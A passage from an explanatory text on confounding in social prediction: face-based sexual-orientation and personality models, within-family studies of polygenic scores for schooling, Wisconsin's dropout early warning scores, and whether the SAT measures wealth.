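Demographics could also have contributed. Wang and Kosinski restricted their sample to white Americans, but Leuner's users came from many countries and several racial groups. Leuner balanced the numbers of gay and straight users, but not their age, race or country. If the three sites attracted different populations, the network could have used any of these as a shortcut.

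### Whether the face reveals biology

In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang count both later studies as successful replications. The studies do support the claim that a model can predict sexual orientation from dating photographs, but they also weaken the biological interpretation, because they found usable information in blurred colours and in the background.

Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. But camera angle and expression can change an outline, and in Leuner's data it was among the least informative parts of the face. They also argue that their network had learned to recognise the same person across different photographs, which should make it ignore superficial features. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier used the output of the same kind of network to tell happy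 from neutral expressions with 92% accuracy, so the network did not ignore such features completely.

Kosinski and Wang also reply that the differences fit the hormone theory, since gay men's faces looked more feminine on average and lesbians' more masculine. But they report the same pattern in grooming and clothing, with lesbians wearing less eye make-up and wearing baseball caps more often. The results of a model that detected only grooming would therefore fit the theory just as well. They now stress that their study was not about the origins of sexual orientation and does not prove the theory.

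Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that studies predicting sexual orientation from faces strip the context from something inherently social. People on a dating site choose photographs to attract particular partners, so we should expect the photographs to carry some signal of orientation. Standardised photographs like those in the political study, with gay and straight participants from the same source, would be a much better test of whether facial structure adds anything to that signal.

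### Personality scores and the pay of MBA graduates

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) used a face model to study the careers of 96,909 MBA graduates. The model estimates five personality traits, including conscientiousness and extraversion, from a LinkedIn photograph. Its developers had trained it on volunteers' photographs and their answers to a personality questionnaire.

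The researchers regressed starting pay on the five estimated traits, then compared graduates in the top and bottom fifths of predicted pay. The difference in pay was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. It fell to 4.3% and 4.7% after they controlled for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, including glasses, smiling, blur and signs of editing. Some of that reduction may be an over-adjustment, since personality could affect pay by helping people get into a better school.

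The listed controls omit parental income and parental education. Either could affect a graduate's teeth, skin, clothes and choice of photographer, as well as the contacts that lead to a first job. In a study reported by Discover, people from richer families looked more attractive in their high school yearbook photographs. Controlling for attractiveness would remove some of this influence, but an attractiveness score from software is only a rough proxy for family background.

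For 273 graduates, Guenzel and colleagues also had a photograph from the business school's directory, taken on average eight years earlier. The two photographs gave similar personality scores, so a temporary feature of one photograph is unlikely to explain the results. The similarity doesn't rule out family background as an explanation, because family background is at least as stable as personality.

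It is also unclear how much of the link with pay comes from personality. In an earlier validation, the estimated traits correlated at 0.14 to 0.36 with people's own questionnaire answers, so the two shared at most 13% of their variance. The rest of the variation in the estimates could reflect class, health or photographic style. The pay figures are also estimates, which a data company calculates from job title, employer, location and seniority. The study therefore shows that the scores predict what kind of job a graduate gets, not who earns more in the same job at the same firm. In the paper's 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues add that graduates earn more when their estimated traits suit their occupation, but family background could also influence who finds a suitable job.

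### Objections to building the models

In a commentary on Medical Xpress (2017), critics called research on an algorithmic "gaydar" misconceived and dangerous to the rights of sexual minorities. Kosinski and Wang answer that they used existing tools to warn people of a threat, and that the threat remains even if grooming explains every difference between the faces of gay and straight men. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the 100 men their best model ranked most likely to be gay would include 47 gay men and 53 straight men. All 100 could be in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

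A model that relies on the conventions of dating profiles may fail on passport photographs or surveillance footage, although the laboratory study suggests that a weak signal of political views would remain in those images.

Gizmodo described the career study as "AI phrenology". Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate using the scores in hiring. They note that an employer could adjust an algorithm to give equal outcomes across races and sexes, but would still reject people for features they can hardly change. If the scores partly reflect family background, that employer would also select by social class while believing it was selecting for personality.

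## Genetic scores for education compared within families

Family background also confounds predictions of schooling from DNA. Geneticists can hold most of a family's circumstances constant, without measuring them, by comparing siblings. This comparison roughly halves the effect of genetic scores for schooling but reduces the effect of scores for cognitive ability much less.

### How a polygenic score works

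People's DNA differs at millions of places. At a typical one there are two versions, and because everyone inherits one copy of their DNA from each parent, a person can have zero, one or two copies of a given version. A *polygenic score* adds up many such variants:

s = Σⱼ βⱼ·gⱼ

Here gⱼ is the number of copies of variant *j* that a person carries, and βⱼ is the variant's weight. Suppose three variants have weights of +2, −1 and +1.5 weeks of schooling. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 weeks.

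The weights come from a *genome-wide association study*, which runs a separate regression of the trait on each variant. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, used data on about 3 million people of European ancestry. They found 3,952 variants that were clearly associated with years of schooling, but each copy of the median variant was associated with only 1.4 more weeks of schooling. A score that combined these with many weaker variants explained 12% of the variation in schooling in one American sample and 16% in another. In the second sample, 71% of people in the top tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 7% in the bottom tenth. But people with the same score differed so much in schooling that the score is of little use for predicting how much schooling one person will get.

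### How chopsticks get a gene

Geneticists often explain the main confound with an imaginary study of chopstick use. Suppose a sample has 500 people from population A, where 90% use chopsticks, and 500 from population B, where 10% do. Suppose also that 80% of people in A and 20% in B carry a variant that has no effect on anything.

| | Carriers who use chopsticks | Non-carriers who use chopsticks |
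|---|---|---|
| Population A | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Population B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Both together | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Within each population, the variant makes no difference to chopstick use. But in the combined sample, carriers are 48 percentage points more likely to use chopsticks, so the regression gives the variant a large weight. This problem, called *population stratification*, occurs when groups within a sample differ both in how common a variant is and in some other influence on the trait.

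No geneticist would mix two such different populations without adjusting for ancestry, but much smaller differences can also distort a score, because it adds up so many variants. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 50% in the south of a country and 51% in the north. On its own, it is almost useless for predicting where someone comes from, since the average number of copies differs between the regions by only 0.03 standard deviations. But if 10,000 independent variants each differed by this much, and each had a small weight favouring the version more common in the north, the regions' average scores would differ by 2.8 standard deviations. The score would then identify northerners with an AUC of 0.98. Real weights don't all favour the same region, but a score can partly detect ancestry even when they don't.

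Family environment affects the weights in a similar way. Suppose a variant helped people stay in school a generation ago, and those people now have more money and books at home. Their children are more likely to carry the variant and to do well at school because of the money and books. The variant would therefore get a positive weight even if carrying it did nothing to help the children.

Researchers usually correct for stratification by adjusting for *principal components*, the main axes along which the people in a sample differ genetically. This is a form of confound regression, and it has the weakness that Westfall and Yarkoni described, because the components measure ancestry imperfectly. They can miss differences between groups that separated only recently. Adjusting for them also doesn't correct for differences between families of the same ancestry.

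### The height reversal

Stratification misled researchers studying height, a trait that seemed much less vulnerable to it than schooling. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans, and a series of studies reported that they also carry more height-increasing variants than chance would explain, which looked like natural selection. According to *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* (2021), a review of research on ancient DNA, most of these studies took their weights from GIANT, a consortium that had pooled 79 studies.

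The reasoning becomes circular if stratification has biased those weights. If northerners are taller for another reason, such as diet, variants more common in the north get weights that are slightly too high. Scores calculated with those weights will then be higher in the north, whether or not selection took place.

Two teams checked the evidence for selection on height using weights from UK Biobank, whose participants come from one country and are more alike in ancestry. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) found that the evidence became much weaker or disappeared, as they reported in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*. In *Why structure matters*, a commentary on both papers, Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019)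 urged great care in using such studies to make claims about the genetic basis of human variation.

Sohail and colleagues still found a small signal of selection within Britain among the variants most strongly associated with height, and it remained when they took the weights from comparisons of siblings. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) compared variants' links to height with a measure of natural selection over the past 2,000 years. The correlation was 0.022 with ordinary estimates and 0.012 with estimates from siblings (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020). Selection may therefore have favoured height slightly, but most of the original evidence for it was an artefact.

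### What siblings have in common

Siblings have the same parents and the same ancestry, and usually grow up in the same home and neighbourhood. Write a person's schooling as

y = δ·s + f + e

where *s* is the person's score, *f* is everything siblings share and *e* is everything else. Subtracting one sibling from the other gives

y₁ − y₂ = δ·(s₁ − s₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

and *f* has dropped out. Repeated on the chopstick data, the comparison would give the variant an effect of zero, because two siblings always belong to the same population. This is a stratified analysis in which every family is its own stratum. Since the researcher never has to measure parental education, it also avoids the false associations that a badly measured confound leaves behind.

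Siblings also differ in *e*, for example in birth order or teachers, but this should not bias the result, because when a parent has two different versions of a variant, the child inherits one at random. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) compares this to randomly assigning people to treatment and control groups in an experiment. Researchers who have the parents' DNA can use the same randomness without siblings by adding the parents' scores to the regression. The regression then estimates the effect of the child's random departure from the score that the parents' DNA would predict.

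The coefficient δ is the *direct effect* of the score. The coefficient from an ordinary regression on unrelated people, β, is the *population effect*. The ratio δ/β would be 0 if the score predicted schooling only through its correlation with ancestry or family background, and 1 if that correlation contributed nothing. The square of the ratio is the share of the score's explained variance that comes from its direct effect. For example, a score that correlates 0.36 with schooling explains 13% of the variance. If the ratio were 0.556, the direct effect would be 0.20, which accounts for only 4 of those 13 percentage points.

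### Results for schooling and for cognition

Okbay and colleagues estimated the ratio for four traits, using about 53,000 people with siblings in the data and 3,500 with both parents.

| Trait that the score was built to predict | Ratio of direct to population effect | Share of explained variance due to direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.96 | 93% |
| Height | 0.91 | 83% |
| Cognitive performance | 0.82 | 68% |
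| Years of schooling | 0.56 | 31% |

The height score does well here, although weights for height had produced false evidence of natural selection. A small amount of stratification hardly affects predictions for individuals in one country, but it can dominate a comparison between countries, because the errors in thousands of weights all add up in the same direction.

Genetic scores for other measures of social position also have smaller effects within families. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* (2024) reports that the effects of scores for occupational status fell by more than half in comparisons between siblings in UK Biobank, with similar falls for education and income. Choice of field of study may be an exception. *Genetic associations with educational fields* (2025) found no significant difference between direct and population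 effects in 17,705 people, but the effects were so small that the test could easily have missed one.

Estimates for cognition vary more. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019) reported a 48% drop for IQ, which seems to contradict the ratio of 0.82. Part of the disagreement arises because that study compared effects within families with effects *between* families, whereas a population effect is a mixture of the two. If siblings' scores correlate 0.5, a 48% drop corresponds to a ratio of about 0.59. That is still well below 0.82, and the two studies also used different scores, tests and age groups. At the high end, researchers at a company that sells a genetic predictor have reported a ratio of about 0.88 for a short reasoning test, but they keep part of their method secret.

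The ratio also depends on the score used and the outcome predicted. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (2026) examined IQ in 4,968 British children whose parents' DNA was known or could be inferred. Scores for schooling and for cognition both had direct effects on IQ, though these were weaker than their population effects. A third score, for the non-cognitive traits that go with education, had no detectable direct effect on IQ, so its apparent effect probably came from the family or from stratification. In *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* (2024), however, the same kind of score did have a direct effect on school achievement, with about half of its effect remaining when siblings were compared.

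A loss of statistical significance within families is weaker evidence of confounding than a drop in the size of the effect. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026) identified 26 variants associated with educational achievement in Norwegian data, and only one was still significant after adjustment for the parents' DNA. But 93 of the 98 variants for height, a trait with little confounding, also lost significance. The adjustment increased the margin of error by more than a third, which would push many real effects below the strict threshold for significance.

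### Why the schooling score loses so much

The gap for schooling could come from the home that parents provide, stratification, or *assortative mating*, people's tendency to have children with partners who resemble them.

Assortative mating makes people who carry some schooling-related variants more likely to carry others. If well-educated people tend to marry each other, their children often inherit such variants from both parents, including many that the score does not cover. A person with a high score probably has these other variants too, and the population effect includes their contribution. Siblings inherit variants on different chromosomes independently, so most of this extra contribution disappears when siblings are compared. Part of the gap may therefore be genetic, and it would be wrong to treat the whole 69% of explained variance as environmental.

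Okbay and colleagues found that partners' genetic scores for schooling were far more alike than they would be if people chose each other for schooling alone. Partners' years of schooling correlated at 0.43, which should have produced a correlation of about 0.03 between their scores, but the scores correlated at 0.18. The correlation was still 0.09 after adjustment for schooling and 40 principal components. Partners must therefore resemble each other in other ways that correlate with the score, possibly including personality, social class and where they lived when they met. All of these could help the score to predict schooling.

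Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, examined the weights themselves. They estimated each variant's direct effect by adding the parents' DNA to the regression:

y = δ·g + α_f·g_father + α_m·g_mother + e

If people mate at random, the ordinary weight β is the direct effect δ plus the average of the two parental coefficients, which absorbs the confounding. Even after the standard adjustment for principal components, 48% of the variance in the ordinary weights for schooling was unrelated to the direct effects, compared with 11% for height.

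Tan and colleagues consider stratification the likely main cause, and the differences between their samples support this. The ordinary weights for schooling had an average correlation of 0.55 with the direct effects in individual samples, and 0.69 in the pooled samples. Patterns of ancestry and wealth differ from place to place, so pooling would partly cancel out errors due to stratification. Assortative mating alone fits the results poorly. It should cause a weak score to lose more of its effect within families than a strong one, but the weaker score, built from direct effects, lost less.

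The confounding also affects conclusions about shared biology. Ordinary estimates gave a genetic correlation of −0.29 between schooling and body mass index, which would suggest that many of the same genes lead to more education and lower weight. The correlation was only −0.07 when estimated from direct effects.

Cognitive performance appears much less confounded than schooling in this study. Common variants accounted for about 19% of its variation using either population or direct effects, while the figure for schooling fell from 14% with population effects to 7% with direct effects. But confounding may be raising the population effect for cognitive performance while selection bias lowers it. People who volunteer for health databases tend to be better educated than average, which makes volunteering a collider if both genes and family background influence who joins. Among volunteers, those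 with fewer of the relevant variants will tend to have had other advantages, and this lowers the population effect. Tan and colleagues think that such selection partly explains why the population weights for cognitive performance were too small on average. A ratio near 1 between the direct and population estimates is therefore good evidence of a direct effect, but it doesn't prove that the population estimate is free of confounding.

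### Whether social scientists should use the scores

Many surveys now supply polygenic scores, and some researchers describe them as measures of a person's "genetic potential" for education. Critics object that this description presents social advantage as an inborn quality. If a school's pupils come from poor families, confounded scores will make their potential look low, and the school's bad results will seem as good as could be expected. Critics also doubt that even a perfect score would be useful, since researchers can measure grades, skills and family circumstances directly.

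Defenders reply that within-family studies largely solve the problem, and that the critics rely on those same studies to show how large it is. They add that ordinary social research is confounded in the other direction, since supportive parents also pass on their genes and a link between parenting and school results may be partly genetic. Turkheimer, in *Is Tan et al. The End of Social Science Genomics?*, is more sceptical about the scores, but calls the within-family work "a remarkable and laudable effort" to find out how much of the scores' apparent effect came from culture or family background.

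The defenders are right about the method, but most schooling scores in common use still have ordinary weights, and the critics are right about those. A researcher who controls for such a score to isolate an environmental effect, such as that of parental income, will remove part of the effect because the score partly reflects parental income. Scores built from direct effects would be better, but they are still weak predictors. In a test by Tan and colleagues, one explained 1.8% of the variation in an educational outcome, while an ordinary score from the same data explained 5.3%.

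### Problems that siblings cannot solve

A direct effect found in one population may not hold in another. When Okbay and colleagues applied their schooling score to Americans of African ancestry, it explained 1.3% and 2.3% of the variation in two samples, or 11% and 15% of what it explained among people of European ancestry. Most variants in a score are markers usually inherited together with the variants that affect the trait, and these patterns of inheritance differ between populations. In a British sample, however, the score lost more accuracy than differences in these patterns and in the variants' frequencies could explain, so other causes, such as different environments, probably contributed. A difference in average scores between ancestry groups is also poor evidence of a genetic difference in the trait, for the same reason that researchers drew wrong conclusions about northern and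 southern Europe from the height scores.

The sibling test also counts an effect as genetic if it works through how other people treat someone. Lee and Morris trace this objection back at least to Jencks and colleagues in 1972. In Jencks's thought experiment, a country bars red-haired children from school. Red-haired children would get less schooling than their siblings without red hair, so the variants for red hair would pass the sibling test with a large direct effect. The effect would be causal, since a child born with different variants would have gone to school, but it would vanish if the country lifted the ban. In statistical terms, the ban is a mediator. Real societies treat people differently according to skin colour, height, weight and attractiveness, all of which vary between siblings.

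Lee and Morris answer that the variants most strongly associated with IQ tend to lie in parts of the genome involved in the development of the nervous system and the connections between nerve cells. This would be surprising if the variants acted mainly through physical appearance. But they could still act through how other people treat the child, because people respond to behaviour as well as looks. For example, a variant that acts in the brain to help a young child sit still may affect schooling mainly because teachers prefer children who do so.

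## Student dropout scores and college admission tests

Genetic scores predict schooling too weakly to guide decisions about individual students, but schools and colleges use other predictions for this purpose. Two well-studied examples are a dropout score from Wisconsin and the SAT, an American college admission test. Critics suspect that both mostly measure family background. In both cases, the findings depend heavily on whether researchers look at the background of each student or of the whole school.

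### A dropout score with race and income among its inputs

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scored the state's public middle school students from 2012 to 2023. A student's score, from 0 to 100, estimated the chance of finishing high school within four years. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defined students as "high risk" if their score plus a margin of error was below 78.5, "low risk" if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate risk" otherwise.

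*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated DEWS using the records of about 215,000 eighth graders. DEWS had more than 40 inputs. Some described the student, such as race, sex, attendance, test scores, suspensions and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Others described the student's year group at school, such as its average test scores and the share of students who were not White. DEWS received race and class directly, whereas an X-ray or voice model has to detect them in its input. The question is therefore how much schools could learn from its scores beyond what they could infer from a student's background.

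DEWS ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students.

### False alarms by race

The news site The Markup investigated DEWS in 2023. Two Black students whom the site had interviewed wrote a follow-up essay, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (Townsend, 2023). The essay reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students.

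The first figure must refer only to the warnings, since the low-risk predictions were almost always right. By Perdomo and colleagues' percentages, about 110 of every 1,000 students had the high-risk label, and 77 of them graduated on time anyway. About 35 of the other 890 did not graduate on time. If we count the label as a prediction of dropout, DEWS was wrong for 70% of the students it flagged but only 11% of all students. Most warnings of an uncommon outcome will be false unless the predictor is extremely accurate. Extra tutoring does little harm to a student who would have graduated anyway, but the label itself may be discouraging, as the two students argued.

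The racial difference is harder to interpret because Perdomo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

Both findings can be true because there are two ways to count false alarms. The table shows a hypothetical example, with graduation rates close to Wisconsin's for White and Black students in 2019–20.

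| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 400 |
| Flagged, but graduate on time | 38 | 260 |
| Share of graduates who were flagged | 4% | 35% |
| Share of warnings that were wrong | 76% | 65% |

In this example, Black students who go on to graduate are almost nine times as likely as White students who graduate to have been flagged as a dropout risk, yet warnings about Black students are more likely to be correct than warnings about White students. As with the chest X-ray models, equalising one kind of error would make the other more unequal.

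### Predicting dropout from the school alone

Perdomo and colleagues asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another on only "environmental" features, with no information about the individual student. These features included the size and average test scores of the student's year group, the district's median income and its spending per pupil. They then tested both models on about 40,000 other students. Among the 11% whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time. For the environmental model, the figure was 68%.

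Segregation between schools can produce this result. Suppose 96% of 500 students from better-off families graduate, and 70% of 500 students from poor families do, so 170 students do not graduate. The 1,000 students attend two schools of 500 each, and a support programme has 500 places. The table shows how many of the 170 the programme would reach.

| How the programme chooses students | Each school 90% one group | Each school half and half |
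|---|---|---|
| At random | 85 | 85 |
| By school | 137 | 85 |
| By family income | 150 | 150 |

Choosing everyone at the poorer school works almost as well as knowing each family's income when the schools are segregated, but knowing a student's school is useless when they are mixed. Wisconsin is closer to the segregated case. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all students who leave without a diploma. Over two-thirds of the students in those five are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches.

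Segregation also means that removing race from the inputs would not have removed information about race. When Perdomo and colleagues used only environmental features to guess whether a student was White, they were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the more common answer.

In the example, the schools have no effect on graduation and predict it only because they are proxies for family income. Perdomo and colleagues present their results as support for the view that dropout is structurally determined, but the predictions alone cannot show whether better schools would help. Comparing students who won a lottery for school places with those who lost would be a better test.

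They also argue that students at the same school have similar chances of graduating, whatever their individual characteristics. This is too strong, because adding individual features raised the AUC by 0.082, or about 10%, which implies a rise from about 0.80 to 0.89. Attendance was the most useful addition. The environmental model's AUC of 0.80 matches that of DEWS, but the comparison is not quite fair. DEWS had to predict outcomes for later year groups, while the new models were trained and tested on students from the same years.

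### Whether individual scores would help more students

With 110 places for every 1,000 students, the full model would reach about 43 who would not otherwise graduate on time, and the environmental model about 35. Perdomo and colleagues consider this difference irrelevant. If help raises every recipient's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, choosing recipients with either model produces 5.5 extra graduates.

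That conclusion assumes that help works equally well for everyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. If help instead worked for one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate, using the full model would produce 5.4 extra graduates and using the environmental model 4.4. But the environmental model could also produce more extra graduates than the full model, because the students it chose had better attendance and test scores and so may have been easier to help.

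Choosing by school overlooks struggling students at good schools. About 10% of the test students fell outside the environmental model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues respond that good schools have fewer such students and more staff time for each. Choosing by school also makes it possible to fund measures that no student can receive alone, such as smaller classes.

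### The uncertain effect on graduation

Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design* to test whether the high-risk label helped students. This method compares people just above and just below a threshold. Students whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are very similar, but only those below the threshold get the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the threshold is probably an effect of the label. Like a comparison of siblings, this method controls for family background without measuring it.

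Among 1,888 students within one point of the threshold, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimate fell to 2.4 points when the sample included everyone within two points of the threshold. It was 1.8 points for non-White students and 2.8 for those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, again with intervals that included zero. The label may have helped, but the evidence is weak, especially for the groups whose graduation rates the state most wanted to raise. The method also compares students who received different labels, so it would miss any benefit that both groups shared.

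Other early warning systems have not produced clear benefits either. In a randomised trial at 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not. A likely reason in Wisconsin is that schools cannot tell from a score what to do. The state recommended starting with high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did.

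The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told school districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS from October 12, 2023, to explore data tools that would meet schools' current needs. The letter does not mention race or accuracy. In August 2026, the department's DEWS page still described the scores as unavailable and the system's future as under evaluation.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of those students were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when schools could still see DEWS scores, so the record is not evidence that schools do better without DEWS.

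### Whether the SAT is a test of wealth

SAT scores rise steadily with family income. Zwick (2012), in *The Role of Admissions Test Scores, Socioeconomic Status, and High School Grades*, found that students from families earning over $200,000 outscored students from families earning under $20,000 by more than one standard deviation in each section. The law professor Lani Guinier called the SAT a "wealth test", but large gaps also appear in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of school subjects for which students have no reason to get coaching.

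A gap in SAT scores between rich and poor students does not show why the test predicts college grades. The test could measure academic preparation, which differs between the two groups. Or it could predict grades only because richer students tend to get both higher scores and higher grades, which would make it a demographic shortcut.

Sackett, Kuncel and colleagues (2009), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Relationship between the SAT® and Freshman GPA*, tested the second explanation with data from 41 colleges. Socioeconomic status (SES) correlated 0.42 with SAT scores among all test takers. If the SAT measured only SES, and SES correlated 0.20 with college grades, then by the multiplication rule from the first section the SAT would correlate only 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.08 with grades. Even if SES predicted grades perfectly, the correlation between SAT scores and grades could not exceed 0.42.

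Suppose the SAT actually correlates 0.45 with grades. The partial correlation, with SES held constant, is

(0.45 − 0.42 × 0.20) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.20²)) = 0.41

so SES accounts for very little of the link. Sackett and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the real data. *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships and in College Admissions* (2012), from the same team, extended the analysis to 143,606 students at 110 colleges. The SAT improved predictions based on high school grades, and controlling for SES made little difference to that improvement. Rigdon, Kostal and colleagues, in *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT–Freshman Grade Relationships*, analysed men, women and racial groups separately, and controlling for SES only slightly weakened the link in each group.

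The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, funded the 2012 study, and Sackett was one of its research advisers. These ties are a reason to look for independent evidence, but the arithmetic is hard to reconcile with the claim that the SAT measures only parents' SES.

### The family's background or the high school's

Rothstein (2004), in *College performance predictions and the SAT*, used University of California data and found that much of the SAT's predictive power came from its correlation with the demographic characteristics of students' high schools. The part of the score unrelated to those characteristics predicted college grades notably less well than the full score.

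Rothstein's result seems to contradict that of Sackett and colleagues, but they adjusted for each student's family background, while Rothstein looked at the high school. Suppose students from a poor high school average 1000 on the SAT and later earn an average college grade of 2.8 out of 4, while students from a rich high school average 1200 and earn 3.2. Within each school, a student who scores 100 points higher earns 0.10 more. If the schools are the same size and scores at each have a standard deviation of 100 points, a regression that ignores the school gives an apparent effect of 0.15 per 100 points, a third of which comes from the difference between schools.

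Adjusting for parental education would remove only part of that third, because some educated parents send their children to the poor school and some less educated parents send theirs to the rich one. A school's average also reflects its teaching, its neighbourhood and other students, which data on one family's income and education don't capture. Errors in measuring a family's socioeconomic status would leave more of the difference in place.

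Removing the whole third may also be wrong. If the rich school teaches better, its students arrive at college better prepared, and their higher SAT scores correctly reflect this. Adjusting for the school would then discard part of what the test is supposed to measure. But if those students do better because they do not need a job during college, some of the test's apparent predictive power comes from their money. Rothstein's result shows that a college learns less from the score than the raw correlation suggests if it already knows about the applicant's high school. The result fits both explanations, so it does not show that the SAT measures wealth instead of preparation.

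The choice of level also affects the common argument that colleges should rely on high school grades because grades depend less on family income than SAT scores do. In a national sample analysed by Zwick and Jennifer Green, the correlation with income among White students was 0.24 for SAT maths scores and 0.10 for high school grades. Within the same high school, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.10. Much of the apparent advantage of grades arises because every school gives its own students a range of grades, however well they would do at another school.

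### Selective admission and added prediction

Colleges know the college grades only of students who enrolled, and those students' SAT scores vary less than applicants' scores do. This usually lowers the correlation between scores and grades, so researchers often correct for it. If the correlation among enrolled students is *r*, and applicants' scores have a standard deviation *u* times as large, the corrected value is

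r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.35 and u = 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.49. The formula assumes that rejected applicants would have earned about the same grades as enrolled students with the same scores. But a college that admits someone with a low score usually does so for another reason, such as excellent essays or athletic talent. Admission is therefore a collider, and the link between scores and grades among enrolled students can be too weak or too strong, depending on whether those other qualities are associated with high or low college grades.

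Rothstein argued that no assumption about selection could justify the methods used in most SAT studies, and proposed a different estimator. This reduced the SAT's estimated contribution by about 20%, a substantial correction.

Researchers also disagree about whether to measure the SAT's total predictive power or what it adds to other information. Suppose SAT scores and high school grades each correlate 0.45 with college grades and 0.50 with each other. Each alone explains 20% of the variation in college grades, and together they explain 27%, so the SAT adds 7 percentage points to what high school grades explain. According to Zwick, Richard Atkinson and Saul Geiser criticised the 2009 study for leaving out high school grades. The 2012 study included them, and also reanalysed University of California data, but still found that SES made little difference. Therefore, the remaining disagreement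 with Rothstein probably arises mainly because one side adjusted for family characteristics and the other for school characteristics.

### Students of similar background at highly selective colleges

A more recent study, *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), used both kinds of adjustment. It analysed 14,620 students at several of the most selective American colleges and estimated how much higher a student's first-year grade average was, on a scale from 0 to 4, for every extra 100 points on the SAT. It converted scores on the ACT, a rival test, to the SAT scale.

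| What the comparison holds constant | Grade difference per 100 SAT points |
|---|---|
| College and year | 0.170 |
| High school grades as well | 0.166 |
| Race, sex, family income and other admissions information as well | 0.105 |
| The particular high school as well | 0.099 |

Background and admissions information accounted for over a third of the link between test scores and grades, a larger share than the earlier studies suggest. That share is not all due to SES, because the added variables included race, sex and whether the college had recruited the student as an athlete. Among otherwise similar students, those with a perfect score of 1600 still had a grade average about 0.4 higher than those with 1200, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

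Comparing students from the same high school hardly reduced the link any further. This is evidence against the idea that SAT scores mainly reflect which high school a student attended, at least at these colleges. But the last figure depends only on high schools that sent more than one student, and these are probably richer than average. High school grades became more informative in this comparison. Their coefficient rose from 0.096 to 0.154, as we would expect if grading standards differ between schools.

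Friedman and colleagues also checked whether SAT scores understate disadvantaged students' preparation. If coaching inflated rich students' scores, poorer students with the same scores should be better prepared and earn higher college grades, but their grades were not higher. Among students who scored 1400, those whose parents had not gone to college had grades 0.07 points lower than others, and those from underrepresented racial groups had grades 0.11 points lower.

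This is good evidence that colleges would not predict grades better by adding points to disadvantaged students' scores. It is weaker evidence that the test measures preparation equally well for everyone. Poorer students might be better prepared than their scores suggest but lose study time to paid work in college. The lost study time could offset their better preparation, so their grades would still match or fall below those of richer students with the same scores.

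The results also may not apply to less selective colleges. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Chicago public school students in which high school grades predicted college graduation much better than ACT scores did. At the most selective colleges, so many applicants have nearly perfect grades that grades may no longer distinguish between them. By March 2025, eight of the twelve colleges in this group had announced that they would require test scores again.

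### The same prediction used to help or to exclude

Zwick and Igor Himelfarb found, in data on about 71,000 students at 34 colleges, that adding a high school's SES can make predictions of college grades more accurate. Predictions from high school grades alone were too high by 0.25 grade points for African-American students and 0.20 for Latino students. Adding SAT scores reduced these errors to 0.12 and 0.09, and adding a simple index of the high school's SES reduced them to 0.09 and 0.03.

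An admissions office that used this model would lower the predicted grades of everyone from a poor high school, including students who would have done well. Rothstein, quoted by Zwick, called a similar policy "affirmative action for high-SES children". Zwick suggests using the index to identify high schools that need more resources, which is also how Perdomo and colleagues would use their environmental model in Wisconsin.

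## Toxicity and depression detected from text

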